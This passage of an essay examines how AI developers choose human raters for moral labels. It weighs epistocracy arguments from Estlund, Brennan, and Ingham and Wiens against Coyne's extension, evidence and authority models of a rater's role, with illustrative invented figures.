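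Selected raters might instead rise to 90% under improved conditions while random raters stay at 62%. The briefing would then be useful only to people with some background, and the developer would have a reason to select raters with that background or to write a clearer briefing. The developer should also compare the errors in each group's average rating, because a panel whose members are individually more accurate can still have a less accurate average than a mixed group whose mistakes cancel out.

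## If some raters do judge better, does that entitle them to decide?

Suppose a developer has found a screen that works. The raters who pass make better moral judgments than other people, even when everyone has the same time and information. The people who failed could still ask why the others should settle how an AI model behaves. The full argument for selecting raters looks like this:

1. Some people judge moral questions better than others.
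2. Observable criteria can identify these people.
3. People who judge better have a claim to supply the labels.
4. So a developer should take its labels from people who meet the criteria.

Political philosophers have long debated a similar argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's views, many democrats reply that political questions have no true answers, and others reply that knowledge of the answers is evenly spread. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive, so he denies that knowing more entitles anyone to rule.

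The first premise about raters is also hard to deny, since few people think that everyone's moral judgment is equally good. The second is much less certain. No criterion has passed a direct test on moral questions, and *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that nobody can identify competent voters either. But the third premise could be false even if the first two are true.

Saying that better judges are entitled to decide may mean only that a developer has good reason to use their labels. That doesn't give them a right to anything, so a skilled rater whom the developer doesn't hire has no grounds for complaint. It may also mean that their verdicts should settle the matter, even for people who disagree. The case for choosing raters this way depends on that stronger claim only if the labels are supposed to settle anything.

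### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can have. On the extension model, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence model, their judgments give the designers reason to believe something, such as that a reply is harmful. On the authority model, the designers have reason to act on the raters' judgments because of who the raters are, whether or not the designers are persuaded.

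The evidence model covers two different jobs, so the table has four rows:

| What the labels provide | Whom to choose | Do deliberative criteria fit? | If raters disagree with the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' views | People likely to judge as the designers would | Only if they help raters do that | The designers can overrule them |
| Evidence about moral facts | People who judge such questions well | Yes, if the criteria work | The designers should reconsider |
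| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Mostly not | The designers may have misread the public |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not as a way of ranking people | The designers should comply, within limits |

The evidence model divides in two because evidence about what is right and evidence about what people think is right come from different sources. One of Coyne's examples is whether it is offensive for an AI model to reproduce offensive words from popular music, which he thinks depends on the community's standards. If 70% of the public would find a particular lyric offensive, but only 45% of people who know a lot about music would, a panel of music experts would understate public offence by 25 percentage points, however thoughtful its members were.

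The public's opinion is weak evidence about whether a reply gives a safe dose of a medicine, so a developer should ask people who know about medicines. If moral questions also have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a developer has reason to look for raters who judge them well.

The same distinction affects how a developer checks and combines labels. Agreement among raters can be a sign of accuracy when they are all looking for the same fact, though they may also share a mistake. When they are reporting the views of a divided public, they should disagree, so screening out raters who disagree would damage the data. The developer should also record the 70% figure, not just a majority label.

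The extension model favours people who think like the designers, with one exception. Coyne says that if the designers only want the AI to avoid whatever is really harmful, they should choose raters who are good at recognising harm, even if those raters often disagree with the designers.

A single rater has no authority just from having the job. Coyne thinks a group of raters can gain some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to follow its decisions, as a government does when it sets up an independent agency. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Choosing its members for superior judgment would make it less representative and so weaken its authority.

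This claim is still weaker than a real legislature's. The public hasn't voted for the raters, and the company decides which questions they answer. Random selection makes it harder to accuse the company of picking its friends, but doesn't by itself show that everyone else should accept the result.

Coyne recommends choosing a model for each kind of question. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he rules out the evidence model, leaving the extension and authority models. Deliberative criteria then couldn't be used to choose raters for many of the hardest moral labels. However, persistent disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. Coyne recommends the authority model for deciding whether an AI should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, although he accepts that the election had an objective result. His reason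 is democratic legitimacy, which can matter even when some people know the answer.

### Claiming one role while using another

Suppose a company hires twelve ethicists to label advice about assisted dying. It drops four whose trial labels differ from its staff's, then announces that independent experts have decided the policy. If the advice later hurts someone, the company can blame the experts, even though it kept the other eight because they agreed with its staff.

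Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can lead to "responsibility laundering", in which a company appears to hand some of its responsibility to experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the outcome. Deliberative criteria make this easier, because choosing people for their knowledge and open-mindedness sounds better than choosing people who agree with the company.

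The mixing can also be accidental. In its 2022 project, Anthropic let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless, but it also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' own judgments with the designers', though he allows that it may have been necessary. OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply OpenAI's policy, their own standards or the community's. If raters interpret such an instruction differently, the reward model learns from answers to different questions.

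Clearer questions would help show what raters are being asked to do. Raters asked "Which reply best fits company policy?" are applying the company's policy to new cases. Those asked "Would most people find this offensive?" are giving evidence about opinion, and those asked "Should the system be unable to write this?" are being invited to make a decision. A company could also publish in advance what it will do if most of its raters disagree with its staff, and it shouldn't say the raters decided if it will simply replace their labels.

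If the company openly keeps the decision for itself, people know whom to hold responsible. But a few designers then make choices that affect many other people.

### Why knowing better doesn't make someone the boss

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that people who know what should be done are therefore entitled to rule. A doctor knows more about medicine than her patients, but her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from something else. Estlund argues that expertise alone isn't enough.

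Estlund (2009) uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require people to do something. He thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, but not to everyone. He says he chose the word "qualified" because it is blander than Rawls's "reasonable". People who are honestly mistaken may be qualified to block a justification, but people who think their race should rule the others are not. Estlund says that even if the pope did know God's will, it wouldn't follow that a government could use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

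Estlund tests this idea against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone a vote but educated people more than one. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (Estlund, 2003), he grants that a well-educated population would tend to rule more wisely. His "demographic objection" is that the educated part of a population still might not rule more wisely than the whole, because educated people may share some other trait that makes their judgment worse.

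Correcting the sample may not remove every bias. The government could give extra votes to a group of educated people who match the public by race, class and gender, and could adjust the group again if some religion were underrepresented. But a critic might still suspect that the group contained a higher proportion of racists than the public, which may be impossible to measure. Another might suspect that the group had a bias nobody has identified. Estlund's example is that educated people might be more sexually frustrated, and govern like puritans as a result.

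In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argues that the critics' doubts need only be reasonable, not proven, to defeat the claim to extra votes. He considers them reasonable given the history of such arrangements, but takes no position on whether there is strong reason for them.

This applies to raters in the hypothetical example where screening raised support for a label from 55% to 70%. Even after giving the two groups equal weight, the developer couldn't tell whether the remaining increase came from insight or shared politics. Rawls's ban on defining competence by race or class wouldn't settle this either, since people from any group could pass the screen.

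Estlund's objection also counts against giving extra power to people with lived experience. He says that victims of injustice may have special insight into it, but that injustice can also damage people's judgment. On this view, neither surgeons nor deaf adults can claim the final word on cochlear implants just by saying they understand the implants better.

The weakest part of the objection is that anyone can imagine an unknown bias. Estlund says that some doubts are too crazy to count, but he gives no general test for identifying them. A developer can fairly ask a critic for a reason to expect a hidden bias, for example that everyone who passed went to the same few universities.

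Estlund thinks the authority of a decision procedure depends partly on whether it tends to produce good decisions. A coin flip treats everyone equally, but he doesn't think it would have the authority of an election. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdicts bind people partly because trials tend to reach the truth, even though a particular verdict may be wrong. So a developer who chooses raters fairly still needs to give them the facts and enough time.

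### Brennan's replies

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks epistocracy is easier to defend than Estlund suggests. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argues that its defenders need to show only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks defendants shouldn't have to accept such verdicts, even when they happen to be correct, and that citizens have the same complaint against incompetent voters. He proposes a voter exam.

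This avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but somebody still has to decide where incompetence begins. Reasonable people will disagree about the pass mark, and about whether the exam should cover economics or civil liberties. Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that this makes a voter exam unjust. He replies that voting ages are unjust in the same way and to about the same degree, since some people can vote competently at seventeen. He considers both less unjust than letting incompetent people decide.

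Estlund acknowledges that excluding children from voting is an important challenge to his argument. But nearly everyone too young to vote will become old enough, whatever their race or class, while some people would fail an exam all their lives. Brennan says almost anyone could pass with enough effort. That may be true, but the effort would be harder for people with two jobs.

Brennan also compares voters to surgeons. Requiring a medical degree excludes many people from disadvantaged groups, but he thinks the injustice lies in their earlier disadvantages, not in the requirement. This is a fair point about surgery, but patients can usually refuse an operation, and hospitals can see which patients survive. A developer has no such record for moral judgments, so it has less reason to be confident that its requirement justifies the harm to the people it excludes.

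In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan turns the objection against Estlund's side. Richer people and ethnic majorities vote at higher rates than others, even in countries where voting is compulsory, so real democracies also give advantaged groups extra influence. He then ranks eight systems by how well they avoid this problem:

| Place | System |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enlightened preference voting, in which everyone votes and the government estimates what they would choose if informed |
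| 2 | An enfranchisement lottery, in which randomly chosen people prepare and then vote |
| 3 and 4 | Universal suffrage, with compulsory voting ahead of voluntary voting |
| 5 and 6 | Voting only on values, and a veto for knowledgeable people |
| 7 | Extra votes for knowledgeable people |
| 8 | Votes only for people who qualify |

The ranking comes from argument rather than measurement, and it covers only this one objection. Still, it is awkward for anyone who wants to screen raters, because selection comes last, although Brennan had defended it for voters nine years earlier. The top two systems resemble the statistical estimates and improved conditions that a developer could use instead of a selected panel.

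In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens develop the objection with an analogy to statins, drugs that lower a person's risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because those at high risk are more likely to take them. Similarly, knowledge could improve anyone's judgment, yet the people who have it could still judge worse on average than those who don't.

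Here is how that could happen in the dispute over the tenant's deposit. Suppose half the raters come from affluent social circles, where more people know tenancy law but fewer understand what losing a deposit means to a tenant. The figures are invented:

| | Affluent raters | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Know tenancy law | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of judging correctly without that knowledge | 45% | 65% |
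| Chance of judging correctly with it | 55% | 75% |

Knowing the law makes every rater 10 percentage points more accurate. But four-fifths of the raters who know it are affluent, and they are 55% accurate, while the rest are 75% accurate. The average for raters who know the law is therefore (0.8 × 55%) + (0.2 × 75%) = 59%, compared with 60% for all raters. A developer who kept only those who knew the law would get slightly worse judgments.

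In this example, the developer could raise the selected panel's accuracy to 65% by giving affluent and other raters equal weight, but only if it had recorded affluence and knew that it mattered. Teaching everyone the law would be simpler and would raise the whole pool's accuracy from 60% to 65%.

Ingham and Wiens accept that a larger share of voters would pass a test of competence under epistocracy. But they think nobody has good reason to expect the average voter to be more likely to vote correctly, because nobody can directly measure who does. They also don't conclude that universal suffrage produces better decisions. A developer is in a slightly better position because it can score raters on factual questions, or compare their first verdicts with those a random sample reaches after deliberating. These tests compare the people who would be selected with everyone else, so they can reveal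 the problem Ingham and Wiens describe, to the extent that the tests are a good substitute for an answer key.

### Is rating like voting?

These arguments are about governments, which can put people in prison. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, objects to using superior knowledge to justify coercion. Brennan's competence principle applies to important decisions that governments and juries impose by force. A rater who prefers one reply to another doesn't force anyone to do anything. The company can overrule her, and users can ignore the model's advice or choose another product.

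A company therefore doesn't need a justification acceptable to everyone before it hires a nurse to judge advice about dementia. Similarly, a newspaper can choose its editors for their judgment without asking its readers to approve the criteria. Coyne adds that companies have property rights in their models, a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. He thinks these considerations strongly favour letting companies decide matters of style and give some support to their judgment on other matters.

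The comparison with an ordinary product has limits, because the person with most to lose from an AI model can't always switch to another. A woman with dementia doesn't choose which model her son consults about moving her into a care home. A tenant may not know that a letting agent used one to decide whether to return her deposit. If a welfare office relies on a model to assess claims, claimants can't choose a different one, and the labels that trained it could contribute to a decision that the state enforces.

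If companies hire raters from the same agencies and screen them in similar ways, users have less choice than they seem to. The products may differ in tone and price but overlook the same moral considerations. Being able to switch products would then not make up for having no say in how they work.

The company can overrule its raters, so it has the final say and is the one that owes people a justification. Good advice from raters can be part of that justification, just as a minister can point to scientific advice, but the raters' knowledge doesn't give the company authority over people who never agreed to its decisions.

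People who don't supply labels can still have a say. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that people should take part in deliberation about their own interests, even if they aren't the best judges of those interests. A person with early dementia might struggle to compare fifty pairs of replies, but she could explain what frightens her about moving and object to a rule that ignores that fear. People who take part in the discussion may still have no vote, since, as Estlund notes, an elite could listen politely to everyone and then vote by itself.

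### What different uses have to justify

A developer can use criteria for anything from removing careless answers to appointing a panel with the final say. These uses need different amounts of justification:

| Use | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Excluding careless work | The rater didn't do the task |
| Choosing experts for factual parts | The experts know the relevant facts better |
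| Weighting moral labels | The favoured raters, as a group, make better moral judgments |
| Giving a panel the final say | The panel has a right to settle the question for others |

**Excluding careless work** doesn't require any claim about a rater's moral judgment. If a rater prefers a blank reply to a real one, she probably wasn't reading, and hardly any reasonable person would object to discarding her rating. Brennan's inattentive jury is the closest parallel. The developer shouldn't use disputed moral questions as attention checks, because they could exclude raters for dissent rather than carelessness.

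**Choosing experts for factual parts** requires more justification, but the developer can check their claims. A nurse can estimate how often people with dementia become more confused after a move, and researchers can compare her estimate with records. The developer can use that estimate without accepting her view on whether the son should override his mother's wishes. It should still choose carefully which facts to ask for, because a list of medical risks that omits the mother's attachment to her home would bias the answer.

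**Weighting moral labels** is much harder to justify. A developer that counts some raters' votes three times is doing what Mill proposed for educated voters. Even if the criterion helps individuals judge better, the group that meets it may have other traits that cancel the benefit, so the developer needs evidence that the weighted labels are better overall. It also needs evidence that the improvement isn't just a move towards one ideology. Since some biases may remain hidden, it should keep the unweighted labels and be ready to drop the weights.

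How much evidence a company needs before weighting raters differently also depends on the stakes. It could reasonably experiment with weights for advice on wedding etiquette, but it would need much stronger evidence before using them to train a model that helps decide who gets housing benefit.

A panel with the final say needs authority as well as good judgment. The panel is only advising the company if the company can replace its verdicts at will. If the company binds itself to those verdicts, other people can fairly ask who gave the panel this power, and the panel's better judgment doesn't answer that question, for the reasons Estlund gives.

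A random sample of the public has a better claim to decide, particularly if its members get time, information and arguments from both sides. Coyne allows that a group can have authority partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because of how it was chosen, as with a jury. We can then require a modest level of competence, such as being able to follow the case, but we can't pick the twelve most competent people.

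There may also be a way to give an expert panel some authority. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable that avoids the demographic objection. A company could borrow the idea by letting a random sample of the public choose the panel from a list of candidates, see its reasons and replace its members. The sample might well choose people for their knowledge and fairness, but the panel's authority would come from having been chosen. The company would still control which questions the panel answered, unless it gave the public a say in that too.
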